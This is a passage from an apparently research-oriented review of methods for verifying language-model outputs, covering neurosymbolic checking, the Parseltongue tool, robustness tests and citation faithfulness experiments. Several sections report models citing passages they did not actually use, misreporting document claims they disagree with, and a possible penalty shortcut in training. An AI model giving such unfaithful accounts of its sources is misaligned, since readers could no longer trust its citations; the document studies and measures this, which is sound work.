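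*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to supply the truth values of claims. The program uses one prompt to check whether the model can verify a claim and a separate prompt to check whether it can refute it. It repeats each prompt, takes the majority answer and stores the result, because a proof can't proceed if a claim's value changes halfway through. Allen and colleagues prove that the rules of this kind of logic derive only valid conclusions, and can derive every valid conclusion, whichever values the model supplies, though those values may still be wrong.

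They tested the values on 400 question-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half the answers were wrong. Six models judged the answers using the pair of prompts and, for comparison, a single true-or-false question. The scores below are F1, averaged over true and false answers. The last column gives the share of answers that the models judged true or false, rather than "both" or "neither", when given the pair of prompts.

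| Questions and models | Single question | Pair of prompts | Share judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA, small models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, small models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The pair of prompts improved the score by an average of 0.06 but left 46% of the answers without a verdict. It also took nearly three times as long and used about twice as many tokens. The comparison favors the pair because almost any method scores better if it can skip the hard cases, and the single question had to be scored on every answer. A fairer comparison would be with a method that skips the same number of answers, for example those with the lowest confidence.

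About 30% of the values were "both", meaning that the model reported that it could verify an answer and also refute it. Between 11% and 20% were "neither". Only "both" is a contradiction, since a model may have no information about a question.

In an extended version under the same title, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) broke down the SimpleQA results for one kind of prompt, which asked the models to reason step by step but gave them no examples. OpenAI's models returned "both" 59.0% of the time and "neither" 0.1%. Anthropic's returned "both" 19.6% and "neither" 30.4%, and Meta's returned "both" 52.9%. Questions about video games produced the most contradictions (63.6%), and questions about history produced the fewest (35.7%).

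Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as a sign that the model's knowledge is itself contradictory, but part of the effect must come from how the researchers asked, because the average of the three companies' rates is 44% under this prompt and about 30% across all three kinds of prompt. A model that tends to go along with requests will both verify and refute the same claim if asked to do each. The six models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the rates may not hold today.

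The 2026 version adds a working reasoner and a demonstration with medicines. The researchers wrote 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, including some deliberately false rules, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further claims and prompted GPT-4o to verify and refute each one. It found 92 contradictions between the derived claims and GPT-4o's verdicts, but could still reason about everything else. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

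Twenty-five of the contradictions each involved a different derived claim that a particular opioid is not addictive. If GPT-4o is right, all 25 claims are false. But a single false rule about opioids is enough to produce them, and correcting that rule would remove all 25 contradictions.

The rules and facts did not contradict one another, so a test of the database alone would have found nothing. The 92 contradictions appeared because GPT-4o served as a second source. It was a good choice for well-known facts about common drugs, but like any model answering from memory, it can be wrong, so the count excludes false claims that it labeled as true.

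### How Parseltongue reasons

*Parseltongue* takes its facts from documents instead of a model's memory. A model still reads the documents and writes the logic, and a conventional program does the calculations. Version 0.2.0 works in four steps.

1. The model records facts from the documents, each with a name, a value and a quotation. It can also write rules and formulas, such as one for calculating growth. The program looks up each quotation in its document.
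2. The model writes conclusions and lists the facts and rules that each one uses. During this step it can see the names of the facts but not their values, so it can't adjust the reasoning to reach a number it expects.
3. With the values visible, the model looks for other ways to calculate the same quantities and registers a comparison for each.
4. The model writes an answer in which each claim links back to the facts and quotations behind it.

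The language's standard library includes a logic with four states, which differ from Belnap's. The claim that the bridge opened on 14 September 1931 is *observed* if the town's records give that date and *refuted* if they give another. It is *unobservable* if the records burned and nobody can ever check the date, and *undecided* if the records exist but nobody has checked them.

A claim with several parts is refuted if any part is refuted. It is unknown if no part is refuted but at least one is unobservable, and it is observed only if every part is observed. An undecided part can't be included in the calculation until someone checks it.

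If a sentence states an opening date that is observed, a cost of £90,000 that is refuted and an origin of the stone that is unobservable, the whole sentence is refuted. Removing the cost makes the sentence unknown, and removing the origin as well makes it observed. Belnap's logic would assign "neither" both to a claim whose record has burned and to one whose record hasn't been opened, but it has a separate value for conflicting evidence. Parseltongue's four states don't include such a value, and it handles conflicts through the comparisons in step 3 instead.

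If the program can't find a quotation in the source, it keeps the fact but marks it as unverified, and it also marks every conclusion that uses the fact. Suppose the model records that work on the bridge began in 1928 and that the bridge opened in 1931, and concludes that construction took three years. If the quotation for 1931 is missing from the source, the program marks the opening year and the three-year construction time, but not the starting year, so a reader can see which claims are affected.

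A person can check a marked fact and approve it by hand. According to *Pg Skill Kung Fu*, a guide to a later version of Parseltongue, the mark stays unless the approval includes the name of somebody in the session's log. The guide also explains that the marks are about whether a fact is grounded, not whether it is true.

A comparison takes two values that should agree. The program substitutes one for the other, recalculates everything that depends on it, and lists the conclusions that change. The list is useful because a disagreement that changes no conclusion can usually be resolved later.

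### A false alarm and a missed contradiction

The documentation for version 0.2.0 illustrates this with an invented company that wants to know whether it beat its growth target. Its code example contains these facts:

| Name in the code | Value | Quotation | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| revenue-q3 | 15 | "Q3 revenue was $15M" | Q3 Report |
| revenue-q3-growth | 15 | "up 15% year-over-year" | Q3 Report |
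| revenue-q2 | 210 | "Q2 FY2024 actual revenue was $210M" | Targets Memo |
| revenue-q3-abs | 230 | "Q3 FY2024 actual revenue was $230M" | Targets Memo |
| growth-target | 10 | None | Board memo |

The program calculates growth from the figures in the Targets Memo:

(230 − 210) ÷ 210 × 100 = 9.52%

It compares this with the reported 15% and flags a contradiction. In the documentation's fuller version of the example, replacing 15% with 9.52% means the company missed its target and a $30,000 bonus falls to zero.

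But the two percentages measure different things. "Year-over-year" growth compares the third quarter with the same quarter of the previous year, while the formula compares it with the second quarter. If revenue was $200 million in the third quarter of the previous year, it grew exactly 15% over the year and 9.52% over the quarter, and both figures are right. The flag does point to a real ambiguity, since the 10% target could refer to annual or quarterly growth. The documentation doesn't mention this and presents the difference between the percentages as an inconsistency.

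The same facts contain a much larger conflict. One row gives third-quarter revenue as $15 million, and another gives it as $230 million. If both rows describe the same company and quarter, as the growth comparison assumes, at least one is wrong. Using $15 million in the formula would change growth of 9.52% to a fall of 93%. The report printed below the code lists only the growth figures and the missing quotation for the target. It omits the revenue conflict because nobody had registered a comparison between the two figures, and the program treats "revenue-q3" and "revenue-q3-abs" as unrelated names.

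The printed report should probably have included another warning. The code loads the Q3 Report but never the Targets Memo, so the program has no text to search for the memo's quotations. Under the documentation's rules, both facts from the memo should count as unverified. The printed report doesn't mention them, which suggests that it didn't come from running the code exactly as shown.

This is one teaching example, so we can't infer from it how often Parseltongue makes such mistakes. But the developer chose it to demonstrate the system, which shows that the mistakes are easy to overlook.

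Later versions of *Parseltongue* moved away from comparing reported growth with growth calculated from revenue. The front page of version 0.3.2 still described the comparison, but without the code. By version 0.7.4, *Parseltongue* was presented mainly as a tool for reviewing software, though it still included the revenue demonstration. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, dates version 0.2.0 to 1 March and version 0.7.4 to 28 April.

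A newer demonstration from Parseltongue compares a program with its specification. The specification limits login tokens to 30 minutes and users to three sessions, and it bans MD5, an old function that computes a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The program lets tokens last an hour, allows five sessions and uses MD5. These are real conflicts, because both documents set limits on the same things. Someone still has to convert the units. If the specification had allowed 60 minutes, comparing its 60 with the program's 1 hour would have produced a false alarm.

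### Errors in translating text into logic

The arithmetic in the revenue example was correct. The error came earlier, when "up 15% year-over-year" was translated into a fact called "revenue-q3-growth". The name leaves out the period of comparison. The quotation still includes it, but the calculation uses only the number. A consistency test checks the translated facts, not the original text, so it can miss contradictions in the text and report some that aren't there.

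The documentation for version 0.2.0 says that users need to verify only the basic facts, because the conclusions are guaranteed to follow. Those conclusions depend on both the facts and the rules that the model wrote. As described, the program checks whether a quotation appears in the document, but not whether the recorded value matches the quotation. A model could record third-quarter revenue as 51, attach the quotation "Q3 revenue was $15M", and pass the check.

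Rules are harder to check than numbers, as Parseltongue's guide shows. A paper on cancer contains the statement "all cancers are curable if they are caught early enough". The guide translates this into a rule that a cancer is curable if it is treatable and detectable. It defines "treatable" as a survival rate above 70% when doctors find the cancer early, and supports that threshold with the quotation "More than 7 out of 10 children are cured". The quotation is real, but it reports a result for children, and the guide applies the rule to breast cancer. The quotation also doesn't set a standard for calling a cancer treatable.

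The treatment of missing data changes the conclusion. The paper gives no early detection rate for five of the six cancers. The guide records a missing rate as "false", so those five cancers fail the test for "detectable". The analysis concludes that none of the six cancers meets both requirements and that the paper's thesis therefore conflicts with its evidence. Under Parseltongue's own four states, an observed survival rate combined with an unobservable detection rate would make the claim "unknown". The missing rates don't refute the thesis, although the paper may well have failed to support it.

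The guide acknowledges part of this problem. It tells users to state which steps rest on quotations and which are their own choice of rules, and the program flags conclusions that depend on facts without quotations. These measures would draw attention to the missing detection rates but not to the 70% threshold, which has a quotation attached. The guide also warns against listing rules that a conclusion doesn't need, because the program may apply them in the wrong place and corrupt the result.

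Translation can also fail when a program turns logic back into something a model can judge. Allen and colleagues' reasoner gives the model formulas such as "Nonaddictive(valium)" without rewording them, which works because the names are ordinary words. A model can't judge a claim about "compound7", and it may fail on a label like "hepTox" even if it can correctly state that the drug damages the liver. The result is then "neither", the same as when evidence is really lacking. Ghosh and colleagues avoided most of the translation in their main experiment by starting with knowledge graphs, which already divide facts into subjects, relations and objects.

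One precaution is to record what each number measures as well as its value.

| Quantity | Period | Compared with | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Third quarter | – | $ million | 15 |
| Revenue | Third quarter | – | $ million | 230 |
| Revenue growth | Third quarter | Same quarter, previous year | % | 15 |
| Revenue growth | Third quarter | Second quarter | % | 9.52 |

A program can then compare every pair of rows that match in all columns except the value, without a model having to propose each comparison. It would flag the two revenue figures but not the growth figures. A full table would also need columns for the company and the financial year.

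A model can still fill in the columns incorrectly. For example, if it misreads "year-over-year", it will enter the wrong period. To catch such errors, a program can turn each row back into a sentence for a checker to compare with the original quotation. "According to the Q3 Report, revenue grew by 15% from the second quarter to the third" misreports "up 15% year-over-year", so the row would fail. The same test works for rules. "According to the paper, a cancer is treatable if more than 70% of patients survive" would fail if the original sentence only said how many children are cured.

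## Testing whether results hold when wording, order or evidence changes

When two sources contradict each other, some conclusions follow whichever source is right. Ellis and the town's records give different seasons for the Harwick Bridge's opening but the same year, so "the bridge opened in 1931" is invariant under a change of source.

People also call a result invariant if it stays the same when only the presentation changes, for example when someone rewords the claim or shuffles the passages. The two kinds of invariance need different tests. A program can use logic to determine whether a conclusion survives a conflict between sources, but somebody has to run a checker many times to find out whether its verdict survives a change of wording.

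### Conclusions that survive a conflict between sources

Suppose source A reports that a company has 12 factories and a head office in Leeds, and source B reports 14 factories and the same head office. The two factory counts can't both be true. Dropping one or the other gives two *largest consistent selections*, which are sets of statements to which no other statement from the sources can be added without a contradiction. A conclusion is robust if it follows from both selections.

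| Conclusion | Follows if A's count stays | Follows if B's count stays | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head office is in Leeds. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company has more than ten factories. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company has exactly 12 factories. | Yes | No | No |
| The company has exactly 14 factories. | No | Yes | No |

The philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor set out this approach in 1970 in *On Inference from Inconsistent Premisses*. They also defined a looser standard, under which a conclusion has to follow from only one of the selections. Both "exactly 12" and "exactly 14" meet that standard, so conclusions that meet it can contradict each other. Deleting every disputed statement would be too cautious, because without either count, nothing shows that the company has any factories.

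Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki brought the idea to databases in *Consistent Query Answers in Inconsistent Databases* (1999). They call a consistent database that differs as little as possible from the original a *repair*, and they accept an answer only if every repair gives it. The number of repairs grows quickly. A database with two conflicting rows for each of 30 companies has 2³⁰ repairs, more than a billion, because each repair keeps one row per company. For some kinds of question, a program can avoid building the repairs by changing the question. Instead of looking up a company's number of factories, it looks for a number that doesn't conflict with any other row.

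Someone also has to decide whether one item means a single statement or a whole source. If only A said the head office was in Leeds, that conclusion would survive when a program drops single statements but not when it drops whole sources. Dropping one statement makes sense if A's count is probably a typing error, but dropping the whole source makes more sense if A may be describing a different company, because then everything in it is suspect.

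Parseltongue requires a true statement to hold under every valid combination of observations and their consequences. This is the same as Rescher and Manor's strict standard if a "valid combination" is a largest consistent selection, but the developer's description doesn't define "valid". Without "largest", the claim about the head office would count as a consistent combination on its own, and nothing about factories follows from it. In practice, the software's comparisons come close to the strict standard. If a model registers the two factory counts as values that should agree, the program substitutes 14 for 12 and lists the conclusions that change. "More than ten factories" would not be on the list, because it holds for both counts.

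However, a claim can pass and still be false. With only one source there is only one selection, so everything in that source survives, including its mistakes. If A and B both copied the head office from the same outdated directory, that error survives too. The standard also doesn't account for how many sources support a claim or how reliable they are. A third source with an independent count of 14 factories would be a good reason to prefer 14, but the selection with 12 would still exist, so the exact number would remain unsettled.

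### Three ways to measure stability

A checker's verdict on a claim should stay the same if someone rewords the claim, translates it, puts the passages in a different order or just runs the checker again. Three scores are useful here:

average score = correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts

share right every time = items with no wrong verdicts ÷ all items

flip rate = changed versions whose verdict differs from the original's ÷ all changed versions

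Suppose a checker judges ten claims about the bridge, each in its original wording and in four other wordings, which makes 50 verdicts.

| Claims | Correct verdicts | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Seven claims, right in all five wordings | 35 of 35 | 0 of 28 |
| One claim, wrong in all five wordings | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| One claim, right in the original and wrong in one rewording | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| One claim, wrong in the original and right in two rewordings | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
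| Total | 41 of 50 | 3 of 40 |

The average score is 82%, the share right every time is 70%, and the flip rate is 7.5%. The flip rate is the only one of the three that a tester can calculate without knowing the correct verdicts, but it misses the claim that the checker got wrong in every wording. The average score can miss flips, because it stays the same when a rewording turns one correct verdict into a wrong one and one wrong verdict into a correct one.

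Each kind of change has its own complications. If the model always picks its most likely next token, repeating a run tests nothing because the output will normally be identical. Five passages can appear in 120 orders, but five runs are enough to put each passage in each position once. Some passages, such as one that begins "the figure above", can't be moved safely. Translation can alter a claim, and a model may handle the same facts differently in another language, as Grok 4.3 did in Santillana's test with Formula 1 data.

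Testers should vary the checker's instructions too, since the wording of the prompt greatly affected GPT-4o's verdicts in FACTS Grounding.

### Right on average and right every time

If a checker is right 97% of the time, and a mistake on one try does not change the chance of a mistake on the next, it will be right five times in a row on about 86% of items (0.97⁵).

In practice, errors are rarely spread evenly across claims, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose a checker judges 100 claims five times each and is right 97% of the time on average. If it always gets the same three claims wrong, it gets the other 97% right every time, however often the test is repeated. If its 15 errors all fall on different claims, it gets only 85% right every time. The same average can therefore mean anything from 85% to 97%, and only repeated tests can show where a checker falls in that range.

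This affects how much repetition can help. If errors were independent, a majority vote over five tries would cut an error rate of 3% to about 0.03%. But voting doesn't lower the error rate at all if the same three claims fail every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer simple questions. It gave 18 models 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. A typical task is to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

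The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but earned credit for only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have earned credit for about 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families, so most of its errors must have fallen in a few families. Claude Fable 5.2 earned credit for 73.7%, and the weakest model for 18.6%.

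These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. People also get some of the questions wrong. At least three of four human raters had to answer each starting question correctly, but Faisal gives the raters' average on a single attempt as 90.8%, below the best models. Variations of a question can have different correct answers, so the exam measures whether a model is right every time, not whether its answer stays the same.

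Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families with images and 57 with text alone. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The results are therefore more worrying for a checker that reads charts and scanned pages than for one that reads plain text.

Different models can also fail on the same items. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models each tried 2,876 items three times. All eight failed every time on 461 items (16%), so a second model would not have corrected the first on any of these. Even if each model had only a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, 24 independent tries would all fail on only about one item in 17 million. Some of the 461 may have a wrong answer key, but most are probably hard for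 all current models in the same way.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

A rewording test only works if the new version of a claim means the same as the old one. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of scientific claims checked against tables and figures, has annotators judge this by trying to imagine evidence that would support one version but not the other. If such evidence could exist, the meaning has changed. Under this rule, "20% better" and "20.0001% better" are different claims, because a table showing exactly 20% supports only the first.

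The rule is sound, but the annotation guide doesn't always follow it. The guide treats "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same claim in a different tone. If a method wins six of ten comparisons, that might justify "arguably" but not "consistently", so the two versions fail the guide's test. A checker that accepted "arguably" and rejected "consistently" would be right, but the study would count its verdicts as a flip.

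Automatic rewording quite often changes a claim's meaning. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested two automatic rewordings of 191,817 claims, one in an authoritative tone and one presenting the claim as a consensus. A language model judged whether each version still answered the same yes-or-no question as the original, and it passed 97.2% of the authoritative versions but only 80.8% of the consensus versions. One likely reason for the lower rate is that "most historians agree that the bridge opened in 1931" is a claim about historians, which could be false even if the date is right.

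Including rewordings that change the meaning can inflate a test's flip rate. Suppose 192 of 1,000 rewordings change the meaning, and a checker correctly changes its verdict on half of them, or 96. It also wrongly changes its verdict on 3% of the other 808, or about 24. The measured flip rate is then 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, which is four times the real rate of 3%.

Having a checker judge several versions of each claim can reduce its dependence on wording. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes this because language models that act as judges are sensitive to phrasing. The method generates paraphrases of the claim and uses them in the score, so that a claim isn't marked down for its sentence structure. In a preliminary experiment with a small model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers found that the benefit they had seen on multiple-choice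 questions carried over to FEVER, a standard set of fact-checking claims. Using several versions helps only when the checker judges some of them correctly.

### Changing the evidence

A checker that always answers "supported" has a flip rate of zero on every test described so far. To expose it, a tester has to change the evidence as well as the presentation. For example, if the claim is that the Harwick Bridge opened in the spring of 1931 and page 42 of Ellis gives that date, the tester can change the date on the page and see whether the checker still answers "supported".

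| Change to the evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence about the bridge. | Not supported |
| Change 1931 to 1933. | Contradicted |
| Replace the page with one about a different bridge. | Not supported |
| Add a page about a canal. | Supported, as before |
| Reword the page but keep the date. | Supported, as before |

The first three changes measure responsiveness, and the last two measure invariance. A useful summary is the share of verdicts that change when they should, minus the share that change when they shouldn't. The figures in the last row below are invented.

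| Checker | Changes when it should | Changes when it shouldn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between "supported" and "not supported" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A good checker | 90% | 3% | 87 points |

Both useless checkers score zero, one because it never responds and the other because it responds to nothing in particular.

Removing evidence can also show that a judge relies on its own knowledge, as it did with GPT-4o in the INTEGROUND study. Altering a well-known fact is a harder test than deleting it, because the source then contradicts what the model has learned.

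*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how accurately models report a document's claims when they are inclined to disagree with them. Claude Sonnet reported the claims as written for 66.7% of official-sounding documents that conflicted with what it had learned, and for about 99% of documents that agreed with it. When the model was told to reason step by step, the rates fell to 10.3% and 42.4%, respectively. It often reasoned about whether the document was credible instead of reporting its claims, and some of its answers treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

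A checker should judge whether a source supports a claim separately from whether the source is right, for example "the page supports this claim, but the page may be wrong". Doubting a strange document can be sensible, and a reader who wants the truth may welcome it. But if the checker mixes its doubts into the verdict on support, the verdict no longer reports what the source says.

### Citations to passages the model did not use

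Changing the evidence can also help show whether a model used the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A post-rationalised citation fails the last condition, but it can meet the other two and look exactly like a faithful one.

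Wallat and colleagues point out that if someone alters the relevant fact in a faithfully cited document, either the answer should change or the model should reach it in another way. Suppose a model answers "1931" and cites page 42, and a tester changes the year on that page to 1933. If the citation was faithful, the model should no longer answer "1931" unless it reaches that answer in another way.

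| New answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 1933, citing Ellis | The answer depends on the page. |
| 1931, citing the town's records | The model has switched to other evidence. |
| 1931, with no citation | The model is answering from memory. |
| 1931, citing Ellis | The model didn't take the date from the page it cites. |

Faithful citations should also stay where they are when someone adds irrelevant material. Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to test this, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated it with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their version has three steps.

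1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

The passage that the model first cited stays in place, so a model that cites passages for their meaning should keep citing it. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

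The program always copies the four consecutive words with the most letters. From "The Harwick Bridge opened in the spring of 1931", it would copy "The Harwick Bridge opened". If those four words were added to the end of a page about canals, the page still wouldn't include the date the bridge opened.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and on three search agents other researchers trained from it. The table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage the sentence had not cited before.

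| Set of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the rate for Wikipedia questions as about one citation in seven. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate was one in eleven on QAMPARI and one in 35 on RAGTruth. They don't know why the RAGTruth rate was so much lower, but either its web-text passages or its longer answers could be the reason.

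### Why the test needs a control

A citation might move for some reason other than the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore also measured how often the model cited the same passage without the copied words, and subtracted that from the first rate:

effect of planting = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | words not planted)

The second rate in the results above is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original text, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so it gives its first answer again. That answer did not cite that passage for that claim.

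The control mattered much more in another version of the test, in which the program added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of the altered passages somewhere in its answer. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the program had selected only passages that the model already cited, so planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, the result would have looked like strong evidence of post-rationalisation. When the program counted only citations attached to the sentence from which it had copied the words, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

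In a third version, the program replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted the words in it. This moved 2% to 11% of the original model's citations. Without the planted words, the four models cited the unrelated passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation shows that copied words can influence which passage a model cites. This doesn't mean that 14% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, because ordinary passages don't contain words pasted from the model's answer. The other 86% may not all be faithful either, since a model that answered from memory and then cited the best-matching passage might keep citing that passage after words from its answer were planted in another.

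Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words after the planting. They have not checked by hand how often this explains the result. This explanation is more plausible when the four planted words contain the answer than when they are only "The Harwick Bridge opened". The program also always put the words at the end of a passage, so their position may have contributed to the effect. For 37% of the NQ questions, all five passages came from the same document, so some of the altered passages may already have partly supported the claim.

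Evidence from inside a model makes word matching a more likely explanation for a model's citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other to see which affected the model's tendency to start a citation. Much of the effect came from activations that register whether the same name appears in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in both "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because the answer came from it.

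van Dort and Heuss could also change how often the model cited. Strengthening the relevant parts of the network by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations in simple questions, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the necessary parts by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. That is a large relative gain, but it leaves nearly all of the citations incomplete or wrong.

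### Training on correct answers did not help

The three search agents had been trained through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. In 11 of 12 comparisons with the original model, Khan and Bhuyan found no statistically clear difference in how often citations moved. The exception was R-Search on RAGTruth, whose citations moved 3.0 percentage points more often than the original model's. Training was unlikely to improve citation because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward.

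The experiment could have missed modest improvements. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, but seven points is half the original rate on NQ and more than the entire original rate on RAGTruth. For Search-R1 on NQ, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. The citation results might differ when an agent chooses what to read.

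Khan and Bhuyan suggest, but have not tried, adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. A model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, which would improve its score without changing how faithfully it cites. Planting the words in varied places would make that shortcut harder, and a separate test with altered facts could show whether the citations had become more faithful.

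### Results for larger models

All the models in Khan and Bhuyan's study are small by current standards, but the original experiment by Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations. Its citations moved to the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

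The rate for random passages is close to the rates for the 7-billion-parameter models, which reached 12%. The 57% for relevant but uncited passages is much higher than the smaller models' 3% to 19%, but the difference may not come from model size. Wallat and colleagues copied the exact phrase to which the model had attached its citation, typically two to four tokens, so the altered passage contained the whole cited phrase. They also counted only the 63% to 70% of cases in which that phrase appeared again in the new answer, and they ran no control in which nothing was planted. The results give no reason to think a larger model avoids this problem.

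In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a team compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with its own system on scientific questions. The team's system corrects citations after writing an answer. GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored 0.417 for how well the cited passages supported them, against 0.758 for the team's system. The team concluded that the two commercial models had answered mostly from memory. They may have, but the score can't confirm it, because it measures how well the cited passages support an answer, not whether the model used them.

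*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested legal reasoning by altering inputs, using material from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court and commercial contracts. It concluded that a language model's citation is not sufficient evidence that the model's reasoning relied on the cited material.

Repeating the controlled planting test on a current commercial model would be cheap. Khan and Bhuyan ran theirs on free hardware, and the test needs only a model's input and output text. If the model's settings don't allow identical repeat runs, the tester would have to measure the rate without planting rather than assume it is zero.

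## False and misleading content that passes the checks

A claim about the Harwick Bridge can be false even if it cites a real book, quotes it exactly, agrees with every other claim in the text and stays the same under any rewording. The table lists six ways false or misleading content can pass these checks.

| How it gets through | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong or out of date. | Ellis gives the wrong season for the opening, and the model repeats it. | A better or newer source |
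| True quotations leave out something important. | The model quotes an engineer's finding that the deck is sound and omits the next sentence, about a failing pier. | Reading the rest of the report |
| The text gives a real source a meaning it lacks. | The model cites a real court ruling on tolls for a rule about repairs. | Reading the ruling |
| The claim is too vague or isolated to contradict anything. | "Local people had long hoped for a bridge." | Asking for a source |
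| Several sources copy one error. | Dozens of web pages give the early price as the final cost. | Finding where the figure first appeared |
| A model wrote the source. | A chatbot invents an architect, a website publishes the answer, and another chatbot cites the website. | Finding out who wrote the page, and from what |

A careful reader of the source would catch an invented meaning, and anyone who insisted on a source would catch most vague or isolated inventions. The other four can pass a perfect test of support because the source does support what the text states.

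### Sources that are wrong or out of date

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server to test whether language models would repeat their claims as fact. Chatbots then began to describe the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. An answer citing one of those studies would have passed a lookup, a text search and a test of support, since the study existed and did describe the disease.

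A source can also be correct when written but out of date by the time a model cites it. US law first required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations by 19 January 2025, but extensions moved the deadline to 23 January 2026. A page from 2024 would still fully support the outdated claim that the deadline is 19 January 2025.

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for grading research agents' reports. It tests whether graders notice outdated information, using the TikTok deadline and 19 other fast-changing subjects. For each subject, an agent wrote one report with current information (December 2025), one using only web pages published before January 2025, and one using only pages published before January 2024. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

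| Test | Current | Up to January 2025 | Up to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, coverage of key facts | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |

DeepResearch Bench, an older benchmark, grades reports on general criteria, such as whether they name the law and give a deadline. An outdated report can meet those criteria. DREAM first searches the web, then checks reports for specific current facts, so outdated reports were bound to lose marks. The experiment shows that a grader with no current facts to compare against can miss a year of changes, but it doesn't measure how often agents rely on old pages.

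### True quotations that mislead

Suppose an engineer's report finds that the deck of the Harwick Bridge is sound but that its north pier needs urgent repair. If a model quotes only the finding about the deck, the report supports its claim, but a reader will probably conclude that the bridge is safe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods. Logic can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but readers also infer things that the text never states.

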